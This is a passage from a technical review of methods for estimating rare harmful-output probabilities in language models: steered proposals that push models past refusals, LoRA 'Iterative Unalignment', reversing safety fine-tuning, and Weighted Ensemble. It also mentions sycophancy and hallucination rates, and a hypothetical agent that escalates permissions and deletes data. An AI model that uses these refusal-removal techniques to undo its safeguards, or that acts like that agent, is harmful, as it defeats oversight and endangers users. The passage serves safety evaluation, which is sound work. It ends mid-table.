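Two further controls bring the proposal closer to the target. The first mixes the two models' next-token distributions at every step, with a share α for the target. If a token has probability 0.5 under the target and 0.001 under the steered model, it multiplies the weight by 500 without mixing, but by only 9.8 with α = 0.1. Mixing caps each token's factor at 1/α, so the cap on the weight of a whole output still grows exponentially with its length.

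The second control, *model switching*, uses the steered model for the first t tokens and the target for the rest. Every ratio after the switch is exactly 1, so the weight depends only on those t tokens. In the disclaimer example, a refusal and a harmful answer might already differ in the first few words. They do in one pair of outputs that Angell and colleagues print for Llama-3.1-8B, where the refusal begins by saying that the model can't provide the information and the harmful answer begins by saying that it can.

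Switching works well if the opening settles the matter. Let s be an opening of t tokens and g(s) the probability that the target, continuing from s, produces a harmful answer. The mean square of one weighted sample is then

Σ [p(s)²/q(s)] · g(s), over all openings s

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best possible proposal for the openings gives

V + 1 = [Σ p(s)√g(s)]²/μ²

The relative variance per sample, V, can be zero if each opening leads to harm either always or never. If the only dangerous openings lead to harm one time in ten, V is at least 9, however well the steered model imitates them. The target model often goes back to refusing after it takes over from the steered model, so switching early produces fewer harmful outputs.

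Angell and colleagues write that both controls reduce the variance, but they do so only up to a point. Increasing α to 1, or moving the switch to the first token, turns the proposal back into the target. Mixing can reduce the hit rate long before α reaches 1. If a harmful answer needs five successive tokens that only the steered model would choose, α = 0.5 leaves about a 3% chance of drawing all five from that model.

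### One setting for all queries

A proposal is thus a combination of steering strength, α and t. Angell and colleagues lay out a grid of combinations and choose one with a version of the cross-entropy method that Rubinstein introduced:

1. For each sample, pick a combination from the grid at random and generate an answer with it.
2. Keep the harmful answers and weight each one by p/q_rand, where q_rand is the distribution of the whole random ensemble.
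3. For every combination, add up the weight times log q(x) over the harmful answers x, where q is the proposal with that combination.
4. Choose the combination with the highest total.

Steps 3 and 4 need only one pass of each candidate model over each stored answer, with no new samples. The same passes provide the probabilities needed for q_rand. The classical search approaches the event through easier thresholds, but this method uses a single round, so it works only if some of the steered models in the ensemble already produce harmful answers.

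As in the classical method, the search scores each candidate by its KL divergence from the ideal proposal, a proxy for the variance. It estimates this divergence only from harmful answers that the ensemble produced, so it can't penalise a candidate for missing a kind of answer that no member of the ensemble produced.

To save compute, they ran the search on 10% of the queries, about 31, and then used the best setting for all 313. The search chooses so few numbers that it is unlikely to overfit to the 31 queries. A larger concern is that a single steering strength can't suit every query, because queries differ greatly in how rare the harmful answer is.

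The normal distribution gives a rough idea of how a common proposal affects V. If each query is a threshold and the common proposal has mean 4, an event with probability 3 × 10⁻⁵ has a V of 4.5. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ has a V of 69, compared with 6.9 under the best shift for that event. The common proposal also does badly on frequent events: at a probability of 10%, V is 56, compared with 9 for plain sampling. Steering may therefore be worse than plain sampling for queries on which a model often complies. These queries are easy to find with a hundred plain samples.

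If the search adds up the queries' totals, each query counts in proportion to its harm probability μ, because the weights of its harmful answers average to μ. A query with μ = 0.1 would count 1,000 times as much as one with μ = 10⁻⁴, and the search would choose a strength suited to queries with frequent harm. In the normal example, the shift that the KL criterion picks for a probability of 10% would hit an event of probability 10⁻⁹ only about once in 90,000 samples. Dividing each query's total by its estimate of μ would remove this bias, but it would give noisy queries more influence.

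### Results on harmful queries

With the chosen setting, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per query for each of the five models and compared the estimates with naive Monte Carlo references from 10,000 samples. Most estimates were close to the reference. As the number of samples grew, importance sampling approached the references much faster than naive Monte Carlo did, measured by the average log-ratio between estimate and reference. With 500 samples, it gave nonzero estimates for more queries than naive Monte Carlo did with 1,000.

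The main result is that importance sampling matches the references with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. For such a query the reference has a relative error of 100%. An estimate from 500 samples has the same error if V is 500, so a proposal can match the reference while being much less efficient than a good tilt for a normal variable, which achieves a V of about 5. The comparison also counts only samples, although each weight requires the probabilities of both models, at least up to the switch, and the selection step takes further computation.

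In a separate experiment, Angell and colleagues compared the mean squared error of 500-sample estimates under the selected setting and under several steering strengths. The selected setting had the lowest error on all five models. This is good evidence that the strength matters and that the score is a sensible way to choose it. The experiment does not separate the effects of mixing and switching, because the alternatives differed in steering strength.

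The mean squared error of raw probabilities is also a poor measure of accuracy on rare events. A 30% error on a query with μ = 0.1 contributes a squared error of 9 × 10⁻⁴, while a 100% error on a query with μ = 10⁻⁴ contributes 10⁻⁸, which is 90,000 times smaller. A setting can therefore achieve the lowest mean squared error through its accuracy on frequent queries alone.

### Sycophancy and hallucination

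Angell and colleagues also used the method to estimate how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B show two behaviors other than refusal: sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) and hallucination (making up facts). For each trait they used 20 harmless but leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of an octopus species that does not exist. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted as a hit if it scored at least 50 on both. Strong steering can garble a model's writing, and without the coherence threshold, garbled text could count as a hit.

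For these traits, the steering vector is added to the activations with no upper limit on its strength, and the search also chooses the layer. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive Monte Carlo at every sample size, for both models and both traits. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait. This is expected because naive Monte Carlo already has a V of 2.3 for a trait that appears in 30% of answers, which leaves little to gain.

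Yang and colleagues object that the method needs examples of the event to build its steering directions and hits to tune its proposals, and that both are hard to get when the event is very rare. The objection is weaker for harmful queries than for the other traits. The refusal direction comes from comparing requests, so it needs no harmful answers, and the steered ensemble supplies the hits for tuning. The directions for sycophancy and hallucination come from answers that show the trait. Angell and colleagues got these answers by instructing the model to display the trait, which may not work for every kind of failure.

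### What the references can check

With 10,000 samples, the smallest nonzero reference is 10⁻⁴, or one hit. The exact 95% confidence interval for one hit runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴, a factor of about 220. For ten hits, a reference of 10⁻³, it runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. (Angell and colleagues give the ten-hit interval as an example of the noise, but misprint its upper end.) An estimate that is five times too low because it misses most of the harmful answers would fall outside the interval at 10⁻³ but well inside it at 10⁻⁴.

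They left out the queries whose reference was zero. Judging by the share of queries with no hit in 10,000 answers, this removed about 82% of the queries for Olmo-3-7B, 73% for Phi-4 and 44% of all model-query pairs. The comparison therefore mostly covers the models and queries for which harmful answers are least rare.

Leaving out the queries with no hits also discards a usable test. No hits in 10,000 samples means that μ is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁴. If μ were 10⁻³, the chance of seeing none would be one in 22,000, so an importance-sampling estimate of 10⁻³ for such a query would be a clear overestimate. The remaining queries near the limit have references that are too high on average, because they are the ones that happened to get a hit. If μ is 10⁻⁵, about one reference in ten is nonzero, and each nonzero reference is at least ten times too high, so a perfect estimate would look like an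 underestimate.

Another weakness of the comparison with naive Monte Carlo is that much of the measured gap for rare queries depends on the floor applied to small estimates. Angell and colleagues raised every estimate below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ before comparing it with the reference. With 1,000 naive samples and μ = 2 × 10⁻⁴, the estimate is zero in 82% of runs, and each of these counts as 200 times too low. With a floor of 10⁻⁵, each would count as 20 times too low. An estimate of zero is still a failure at any floor.

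### Estimates far below the references

Angell and colleagues also report estimates too small to check against a naive Monte Carlo reference. For one query about demeaning someone because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5.0 × 10⁻¹², and checking it to within 10% would take 2 × 10¹³ naive samples. If the target gave some other kind of harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶, and the steered model almost never produced it, the estimate would be 200,000 times too low and the samples would not reveal the error. The estimate is best read as the probability of the kinds of harmful answer that the steered model happened to produce. For the same query, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is exactly zero.

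These values come from a study of how much the wording of a request affects the probability of harm. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each query and estimated the harm probability for each rewording. Grok-3 refused four queries, leaving 309 queries and 7,725 rewordings. For the Phi-4 query, the most harmful rewording had an estimated harm probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³, 300 million times the estimate for the original.

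Naive sampling confirms that wording has a large effect. On a subset of 100 queries, 100 naive samples from Llama-3.1-8B produced a harmful answer for 11% of the original queries and 61% of the worst rewordings. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The worst rewording is the one with the highest of 25 estimates. Picking the highest favours overestimates, but 200 naive samples per query broadly agreed with those estimates. This check covers only the high estimates. If the estimate for the original wording is far too low, the ratio of 300 million is far too high.

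The estimates also served as a forecast. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose harm probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of queries have a harm probability above 0.1, the chance that 100 new queries include at least one of them is 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the rewordings and found that it predicted the worst case among the other 70% well. However, they split the rewordings at random, so most queries in the second group were rewordings of queries in the first. The harm probabilities in both groups also came from the same estimator, so this test would not reveal a bias common to both. The forecast depends mainly on the most dangerous queries, whose probabilities are the easiest to estimate.

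### An outside rerun

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) used the method as a baseline in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. On Llama-3.1-8B and three categories of StrongREJECT queries, with 1,024 samples per run, its average estimates were 31% too low, 44% too low and 129% too high. These results are little evidence about steering, because the proposals had hardly shifted toward the event. They produced it in 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of samples, compared with 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25% for the target. Liu and colleagues also describe the method as repeated cross-entropy updates, which differs from choosing once from a grid of steered models.

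Their other test is more informative about proposals in general, because the proposal had a high hit rate and a high ESS, yet its estimates varied more than those of naive Monte Carlo would have. The target was a small model that writes children's stories, and the event was a toxic story, with a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The proposal hit the event in 45% of samples, and the average ESS was 747, which would suggest a relative error of about 4%. But across 40 runs the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, three times the reference probability. Naive Monte Carlo with the same budget of 14,336 samples would have had a smaller standard deviation, 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, although about 84% of its runs would have returned zero, compared with 11% for the proposal.

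### Judges, access and long reasoning

Angell and colleagues acknowledge limitations in their work. Steering requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack, so they suggest looking for proposals that need only the output probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's answer. Their queries came from small existing datasets chosen so that misbehaviour was frequent enough to check, whereas an ordinary request would almost never lead to a sycophantic or made-up answer. They would like to build a model of ordinary users and estimate failure rates on the queries it produces.

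The remaining limitation is that the judge is a language model and makes mistakes. It might not recognise harm produced by a sufficiently capable misaligned model. False positives matter more as the event becomes rarer. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the measured probability can't fall much below 10⁻⁴, even if real harm occurs once in a million answers. The importance sampling estimate may then legitimately differ from the reference, because a steered model that rarely refuses also rarely produces the refusals that the judge misreads as harmful.

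All the experiments used single questions and models that answer directly. Many current models first write a long chain of reasoning, r, and then an answer, a. Angell and colleagues propose to apply the same estimator to the pair, with weight

w(r, a) = p(r, a)/q(r, a)

even if the judge reads only the answer. The estimate remains unbiased, but every reasoning token adds to the mismatch. If the proposal has a KL divergence of 0.01 from the ideal one at each of 5,000 reasoning tokens, the total is 50, and the KL rule asks for about 5 × 10²¹ samples. Averaged over all the reasoning that could lead the proposal to a given answer, w(r, a) equals p(a)/q(a). That ratio would be a less variable weight, but computing it means summing over every possible chain of reasoning.

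Switching to the target early would keep the mismatch small, as it does for short answers, but this helps only if the opening determines whether the model complies. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before it settles on complying or refusing, so the target can still refuse after an early switch. A late switch preserves the hits but lets the mismatch accumulate.

For conversations of several turns, Angell and colleagues suggest using a simulated user to write the messages between the model's replies. The simulated user behaves identically under the target and the proposal, so its probabilities cancel and the weight is the product of the ratios for the model's replies alone. The weights still become more uneven with each turn, and any error in the simulated user's behavior changes the probability being estimated, which reweighting cannot correct.

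## Trained proposals for events rarer than one in a million (September 2026)

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* searches for a steered proposal, which requires examples of the event. Yang and colleagues instead train the proposal, which requires no examples. Their method, *Iterative Unalignment* (IU), changes the weights of a copy of the target model until the copy produces the event often. They tested it on events with probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹, whereas the references for steered models go no lower than 10⁻⁴.

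### The training loop

The proposal starts as an exact copy of the target. Training changes it through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common fine-tuning technique that adds small trainable matrices to a model's weights. One change to the weights alters the next-token probabilities after every possible opening. The result is still an ordinary language model, so the analyst can sample from it and compute exact importance weights. Each round of training has five steps:

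1. Generate 128 outputs with the current proposal.
2. Compute a stand-in score S for each output. S is a differentiable quantity that rises as the event becomes more likely.
3. Compute a penalty R for each output, which measures how far the proposal's next-token probabilities have moved from the target's.
4. Change the weights in the direction that raises the average of S − λR, where λ is the strength of the penalty.
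5. Check how uneven the importance weights are, and adjust λ.

After 300 rounds, or 38,400 outputs, the analyst freezes the proposal, draws fresh outputs and computes the usual importance-sampling estimate. The estimate uses the real event, not the stand-in, so a poor stand-in raises the variance but leaves the estimate unbiased.

### What the stand-in has to cover

In the main experiments the event is that a particular token v appears somewhere in an output of L tokens. The stand-in is the average log-probability of v:

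S = (1/L) Σ log q(v | earlier tokens), summed over the L positions

The proposal assigns v some probability at every position, so S gives a useful signal even if v never appears in training, whereas the event gives no signal until it first occurs in a sample.

A stand-in has low precision if many of the outputs it scores highly are not in the event, and low recall if it gives low scores to outputs that are. Low precision does limited harm. If only one high-scoring output in ten is a real hit, the hit rate falls tenfold, V + 1 rises tenfold and the analyst needs ten times as many samples. Low recall can make the estimate wrong, because training moves probability toward the outputs that S scores highly and possibly away from the rest of the event, which then may never appear among the samples.

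Yang and colleagues therefore recommend stand-ins that are too broad over ones that are too narrow. Suppose the event is that an AI agent gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A stand-in for the delete command alone also favours attempts without the permissions, but it covers the whole event. In a preliminary test, they trained one proposal to produce the token "connect" and used it for five events: the appearance of "connect", and four others that either accepted alternative tokens or required additional ones. The error was lowest for "connect" alone and grew as the event became broader or narrower. This fits an objection by Liu and colleagues that a proposal trained for one event may fail when the event's definition changes.

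A less obvious limit is that step 4 treats the outputs as fixed. It raises the probability of v after the openings that the proposal sampled, but doesn't directly raise the probability of earlier tokens that lead to openings after which v is likely. The ideal proposal would raise both probabilities.

A simplified case shows how this could matter. Suppose the target writes a certain word once in 1,000 outputs, and v follows it with probability 10⁻⁴. After any other opening, v has probability 10⁻⁹. Nearly all of μ, about 10⁻⁷, then comes from outputs with the word. If the proposal could set its probabilities separately after each opening, the best trade-off at one position would satisfy

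s · log[odds of v under q / odds of v under p] = 1/(λL)

where s is the probability of v under the proposal. With λ = 1 and L = 10, s is 1.9% after the word and 0.64% elsewhere. The proposal still writes the word only once in 1,000 outputs, so only about two samples in 100,000 contain the word followed by v. V is then about 50,000. Most runs of 1,000 samples contain several hits with nearly equal weights and give an estimate of about 1% of μ.

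A real proposal uses the same parameters for every opening, so training may make the word more common too. But the example suggests that a stand-in for a failure with several stages should reward each stage.

### Why the penalty is reverse KL

Raising S alone would concentrate the proposal on a few easily found outputs. The penalty that prevents this is a KL divergence with the proposal as its first argument, usually called the reverse KL divergence:

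R = Σ over positions of KL(q(next token | earlier tokens) ‖ p(next token | earlier tokens))

Each term compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary and not just for the sampled token, which makes R less noisy. By the chain rule, its average over outputs from the proposal is exactly KL(q ‖ p). This splits into

KL(q ‖ p) = r · log(r/μ) + (1 − r) · log[(1 − r)/(1 − μ)] + r · KL(q(·|A) ‖ p(·|A)) + (1 − r) · KL(q(·|not A) ‖ p(·|not A))

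Only the third term measures distortion inside the event. The first two come from raising the event's probability, so they remain even when the proposal has no distortion inside the event. At μ = 10⁻⁸, they sum to 4.9 for a hit rate of 30% and 18.4 for a hit rate of 100%. The penalty therefore always works against a higher hit rate, and λ determines where the two balance.

The variance depends on the chi-square divergence inside the event, so penalising that divergence would be more direct. But a batch of samples usually underestimates it badly, and its gradient is also hard to estimate. *On the Difficulty of Unbiased Alpha Divergence Minimization* (Geffner and Domke, 2020) analyses gradient estimates for a family of divergences that includes chi-square and reverse KL. It finds that, for distributions with many independent coordinates, the signal-to-noise ratio of these estimates falls exponentially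 with the number of coordinates for every member of the family except reverse KL.

In one test, they fitted a normal proposal to a standard normal target, starting from a standard deviation of 2. With reverse KL, the fit took about 30 steps whether there were 8, 32 or 128 coordinates. With a divergence three quarters of the way to chi-square, 1,000 steps were not enough for 32 coordinates, even with 10,000 samples per step. The weight in this test is a product of one ratio per coordinate, just as the weight of a 50-token output is a product of 50 ratios.

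Yang and colleagues tried several other penalties:

- A chi-square penalty added up token by token avoids the product, but it left weights inside the event that spread over many more orders of magnitude than those under reverse KL.
- A KL penalty on outputs from the target gave almost no information about the event, because such outputs hardly ever contain it.
- Applying the reverse KL penalty only to hits left the early rounds without any restraint.
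- Reversing the KL divergence at each token, but still on outputs from the proposal, worked about as well as their choice. On one event the pooled estimates were 0.94μ and 0.98μ.

The source of the outputs thus seems to matter more than the direction of the KL divergence at each token.

Reverse KL is known to hardly penalise a proposal for missing part of its target. *Flow Annealed Importance Sampling Bootstrap* describes it as mode-seeking, in contrast to the divergence whose minimum gives the lowest weight variance. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* works through the case where a standard normal variable exceeds 4. Its reverse-KL objective has the same form as the one in IU, with λ = 1 and a smoothed version of the event as the stand-in. Fitting both the mean and the variance of a normal proposal gives a variance of 0.43, and any variance of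 0.5 or less makes V infinite. A language model with a maximum output length can't have an infinite V, but too little probability on part of the event is just as harmful at any practical sample size. Yang and colleagues accept that the penalty can't recover a part of the event that the stand-in misses.

### Adjusting the penalty

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues kept λ fixed throughout training. With a weak penalty, the proposal collapsed onto the outputs that the stand-in favoured most, and its estimates were far too low. With a strong penalty, the proposal hardly moved from the target, and many batches contained no hits. In both cases, the method needed more samples than IU with an adjustable penalty to reach the same accuracy. The number of samples needed follows the same U-shaped curve as for the normal shift, with λ in place of θ.

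The right strength depends on the rarity of the event and the length of the output, so IU adjusts it after every round:

new λ = λ · exp[0.01 · (goal − observed ESS share)]

The ESS share is the effective sample size divided by the number of samples it covers. The rule uses the full-batch ESS with a goal of 0.005 while fewer than 10% of the outputs are hits, and the in-event ESS with a goal of 0.1 after that. It raises λ when uneven weights push the share below the goal, and lowers λ when the weights are even.

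With the published settings, the first phase can only lower λ, because the ESS of 128 samples is at least 1, a share of 0.0078, which is above the goal. The rule also changes λ slowly, lowering it by at most 1% per round and raising it by at most 0.1%. Since λ starts at 10, it must end the 300 rounds between 0.5 and about 13. Early training therefore loosens the penalty gradually, and the weights affect only how fast. A real correction can start only once hits are common, and then it responds only to parts of the event that the proposal already reaches.

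An in-event share of 0.1 is a modest goal. If it reflects the true weights, the chi-square divergence inside the event is 9. With a hit rate of 30%, V is about 32, and an estimate from 128 samples has a relative error of about 50%.

### Events with trustworthy references

The references for token events come from the target's next-token probabilities. For each ordinary output from the target, Yang and colleagues add up

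Σ p(v | earlier tokens), over the positions before v first appears

The event happens when v first appears, which can be at only one position, so the average of the sum is exactly μ. The same outputs can be used to estimate μ for every token in the vocabulary. With 1,024,000 outputs, the relative standard error was 0.74% for the rarest token in 50-token texts by GPT-2 Small (probability 4.0 × 10⁻⁹) and 1.32% for the rarest in 10-token texts by Gemma-2 (1.1 × 10⁻⁹). The same number of naive Monte Carlo samples would have produced 0.004 and 0.001 hits on average.

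The first of these errors corresponds to a relative variance of about 56 per output, so 5,600 ordinary outputs would be enough to estimate that probability to within 10% without any training. IU is unnecessary for such events, but they serve as test cases in which the competing methods use only whether v appeared, as they would for an event without this structure.

The references could miss a rare opening that almost always leads to v. If the target writes such an opening once in a billion outputs, it adds about 10⁻⁹ to μ, but a million outputs would almost never include it, and the standard error would not reflect its absence.

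### Scoring the estimates

Importance-sampling estimates built from many token ratios tend to be too low in most runs, whether slightly or badly, and far too high in a few. Relative mean squared error depends mainly on those few. For example, if 99% of runs return 0.1μ and 1% return 90.1μ, the average is exactly μ and the relative mean squared error is about 80. But 100 test runs have a 37% chance of including none of the high estimates, and the measured error is then 0.81. That makes the method look better than naive Monte Carlo with one expected hit, which has a relative error of 1.

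The quantile log error, the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(μ̂/μ)|, is 1 for this method whether or not the test includes a high estimate. It also weights underestimates more heavily than overestimates of the same absolute size, since an estimate of 0.1μ scores 1 and an estimate of 1.9μ scores 0.28.

The measure ignores anything that happens in fewer than 5% of runs, including estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu note that squared log error, a closely related measure, is not a proper scoring rule, so another estimate can score better than the expected value.

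The main results use a quantile log error of 1, which allows an estimate to be off by a factor of ten. Naive Monte Carlo meets this loose standard with about 3/μ samples, because with three expected hits the chance of seeing none is 5%. A proposal that always misses half of the event's probability has a log error of only 0.3, and one that misses 85% still passes. The strictest level in the averaged results is 0.5, which allows an estimate to be about three times too low. Meeting it rules out a complete collapse, but a proposal that misses half of the event's probability can still pass.

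### Results for single tokens

The full test set had 319 events, of which 246 were single tokens. The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. Each model had one fixed short prompt, either "Once upon a time" or "Tell me a story". Many of the rarest tokens are word fragments or odd strings such as "RandomRedditor". The table gives geometric means over ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ for GPT-2 Small, at an error of 1. The times include training.

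| Output length | IU samples | Naive samples | IU time | Naive time | Gain in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million | 4 minutes | 4.7 days | 1,750 |
| 30 tokens | 255 | 77 million | 11 minutes | 12 days | 1,660 |
| 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million | 37 minutes | 25 days | 949 |

In the averaged results, the gain in time stayed above 800 at every stricter level. Across the 80 single-token tests with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, on both models, the median gain in time was 5,670. For 10-token outputs, Gemma-2 needed 1,445 samples, about four times as many as GPT-2 Small. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's five times larger vocabulary may be part of the reason.

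The average time for 50 tokens was 2,235 seconds, so at least one of the ten events took that long or longer. Training takes 1,067 seconds and drawing 1,103 samples takes another 28, so that event needed at least 46,000 samples.

With only 128 samples per estimate, the average quantile log error was 1.17 for the 60 GPT-2 Small events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, so one estimate in 20 was off by more than a factor of about 15. The in-event ESS goal implies a V of 32 at a 30% hit rate, which would normally give much smaller errors. So the weights of many proposals were probably more uneven than they appeared in the training batches.

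Two features of the test limit its precision. Yang and colleagues trained one proposal per event for each method, so the errors do not include differences between training runs. They also drew 64,000 samples from each proposal, enough for 500 separate estimates of 128 samples each but only 58 of 1,103 samples each. With 58 estimates, the 95th percentile depends on about three of them. When meeting a requirement took more than 64,000 samples, they resampled the stored results and, if necessary, added simulated naive samples.

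Yang and colleagues also tested how much of the gain comes from changing the weights. Versions of IU that trained only a single vector, added to either the model's activations or its output scores, did worse than the full version on 50-token outputs. Two cross-entropy searches over the same kinds of vector gave no measurable gain on those outputs, although they ranked outputs by the same stand-in. The classical weighted cross-entropy update, used to train LoRA matrices, raised the frequency of three events by factors of only 1.4 to 8.8, while IU brought the same events to hit rates between 17% and 62%.

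### Several tokens, and events that are not rare enough

IU did less well when the event required three tokens to appear in a 10-token output. One version required them in a given order, with gaps allowed, and the other allowed any order. A gain below 1 means that IU took longer than naive Monte Carlo.

| Tokens | Given order: μ | Gain in samples | Gain in time | Any order: μ | Gain in samples | Gain in time |
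|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 12 | 0.02 | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.8 | 0.007 |
| the, was, people | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 113 | 0.4 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 15 | 0.09 |
| a, the, king | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 388 | 1.4 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 39 | 0.2 |
| the, was, village | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,020 | 7.6 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 58 | 0.6 |
| the, was, connect | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,090 | 35 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 196 | 11 |

The events in any order are more common, but this does not explain the whole difference. At similar probabilities, "the, was, connect" in any order took 4,096 samples, while "the, was, village" in the given order took 512. Yang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the number of orders the proposal has to cover. The given order accounts for only 7% of the probability of "the, was, village" in any order, so a proposal that produced only that order would give an estimate 14 times too low.

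The stand-ins may also contribute. When the three tokens must appear in the given order, S rewards only the next missing token and stops once all three have appeared. When they can appear in any order, S keeps rewarding tokens that are already in the text, which moves the proposal away from the target without adding hits.

IU is slower than naive Monte Carlo on common events because of the time it takes to train a proposal. Training takes as long as drawing about 46,000 naive samples on GPT-2 Small and about 54,000 on Gemma-2. Naive Monte Carlo needs 3/μ samples for an error of 1, so IU saves time only if μ is below about 6 × 10⁻⁵. For the most common event in the table, in any order, IU took about 146 times as long as naive Monte Carlo.

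In the remaining 63 events, a simple classifier gives the text a probability of being profane that exceeds a threshold. The classifier adds up a score for each word and converts the total into this probability. With 10-token outputs and the highest threshold, 0.999, IU needed 64 samples on GPT-2 Small against 34,858 for naive Monte Carlo, and 384 against 47,311 on Gemma-2. In both cases, drawing the naive samples took less time than IU's training alone. The rarest profanity event has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵, and its reference value is based on only 32 hits, so this test provides little evidence about very rare events.

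### Small models and helpful stand-ins

Measuring the spread of the estimates over so many events took 25 million forward passes on batches of 128 outputs for the single-token experiments alone, so Yang and colleagues used small models and outputs of at most 50 tokens. The gains persisted between 10 and 50 tokens, but an agent's run or a long chain of reasoning has thousands of tokens, and each one multiplies the weight by another ratio.

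The stand-ins were also about as helpful as possible. When the event is a single token, S is that token's log-probability. For a harmful answer or a deceptive action, an analyst would have to devise a differentiable score that covers every form the failure can take, and nobody has yet tested IU on such an event. Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could verify, and write that more realistic tests will need benchmarks with equally precise reference values.

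*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) tests a related method on failures that are more realistic but less rare. The method makes insecure code more frequent by reversing the effect of a model's safety fine-tuning. The reweighted estimates were accurate for short expressions that fail in a single way, but were sometimes far off for longer functions that fail in several ways.

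## Alternatives to a single shifted proposal (2026)

Steering and Iterative Unalignment both sample from one altered model, so the estimate depends on how well that model covers the event. Several groups tried to avoid this dependence in 2026. Some sampled only from the target model and moved the budget between unfinished outputs. Others ran Markov chains, extrapolated from more common events, or searched for harmful outputs and added up their probabilities. All these methods still rely on a guess about where the event lies.

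### Weighted Ensemble

Liu and colleagues adapted Weighted Ensemble, which Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate proteins binding to each other. The method generates N outputs in parallel from the unchanged target and pauses at fixed checkpoints to reallocate the budget. Each unfinished output, or *walker*, carries a share c of the total probability, which is 1/N at the start. One round has four steps:

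1. Extend every walker to the next checkpoint by sampling from the target. Its share stays the same.
2. Sort the walkers into bins with a *progress score*, which is any feature of the text so far that might indicate whether it will end in the event.
3. Give each occupied bin b a number of places n_b, and fill them by drawing walkers from that bin with replacement, in proportion to their shares.
4. Give each copy the share C_b/n_b, where C_b is the bin's total share.

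In the experiments, every occupied bin got about the same number of places. The method therefore splits the walkers in sparse bins into many copies with small shares and merges those in crowded bins into a few with large shares. When the texts are complete, the estimate μ̂ is the total share of the walkers in the event.

The estimate is unbiased. Let g again be the probability that the event will eventually occur, given the text so far, and consider the sum

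Σ cᵢ · g(xᵢ), over all walkers

Before the first token, g equals μ for every walker, so the sum Σ cᵢ · g(xᵢ) starts at μ. Sampling the next tokens from the target leaves the average of g unchanged. Copying also preserves the sum on average, because each of the n_b places in bin b contributes an average of (C_b/n_b) · Σ (cᵢ/C_b) · g(xᵢ), and together they contribute Σ cᵢ · g(xᵢ) for that bin. At the end, g is 1 for hits and 0 otherwise, so the sum is μ̂, which therefore equals μ on average. Since n_b and C_b cancel, the proof holds for any progress score, even a useless one. The method also needs no importance weights, and so no access to the model's output probabilities.

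The progress score affects only the variance, for which Liu and colleagues derive

variance of μ̂ = average of [Σ cᵢ² · Uᵢ + Σ C_b² · D_b/n_b]

The first sum runs over all walkers in all rounds, and Uᵢ is the variance that the next stretch of text adds to walker i's value of g. The second sum runs over all bins at all checkpoints, and D_b is the variance of g among the walkers in bin b. If every walker in a bin has the same g, copying within that bin adds no variance. Without any copying, every share stays at 1/N and the formula reduces to the naive variance, μ(1 − μ)/N.

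Suppose one output in 1,000 opens with a compliant phrase, and a tenth of those outputs, but no others, are harmful, so that μ = 10⁻⁴. Naive Monte Carlo with 1,000 samples gives an estimate of zero in 90% of runs. Weighted Ensemble with 1,000 walkers pauses after the opening and puts walkers with compliant and refusing openings in separate bins. If one walker has a compliant opening, the method makes 500 copies of it, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. About 50 of these copies produce harmful outputs, so the estimate is about 10⁻⁴. If two walkers have compliant openings, the estimate is about twice as high. In 37% of runs no walker has one, and the estimate is zero. The relative error is about 100%, compared with 316% for naive Monte Carlo.

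Weighted Ensemble can copy a promising opening but can't make the target generate one. Its gain is largest when the event develops in stages that are each fairly likely given the one before. Effective sample size is misleading here, as it is for copies of a single particle. The in-event ESS of 50 implies an error of 14%, but all 50 hits descend from one walker.

### Comparisons with proposals

Choosing a progress score is difficult because an early draft may contain no trace of the event. A toxicity classifier, for instance, gives nearly the same score to most half-written sentences. Liu and colleagues therefore clustered walkers at early checkpoints by the model's internal activations, which can predict properties of the final text. At later checkpoints they used the event's own score.

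Their main test was the toxic story with a reference probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, and each run used 14,336 samples. The baselines were their version of the steered-model method and *twisted sequential Monte Carlo*, which guides unfinished texts with a learned approximation of g. The table shows the spread of the estimates over repeated runs. Liu and colleagues report the gain over naive Monte Carlo only for Weighted Ensemble. The other two gains were calculated by applying the same formula to the reported spreads.

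| Method | Mean estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation (× 10⁻⁵) | Error of the mean | Runs returning zero | Hit rate | ESS | Gain over naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered-model method | 1.67 | 3.72 | 34.7% | 10.9% | 45.0% | 747 | 0.63 |
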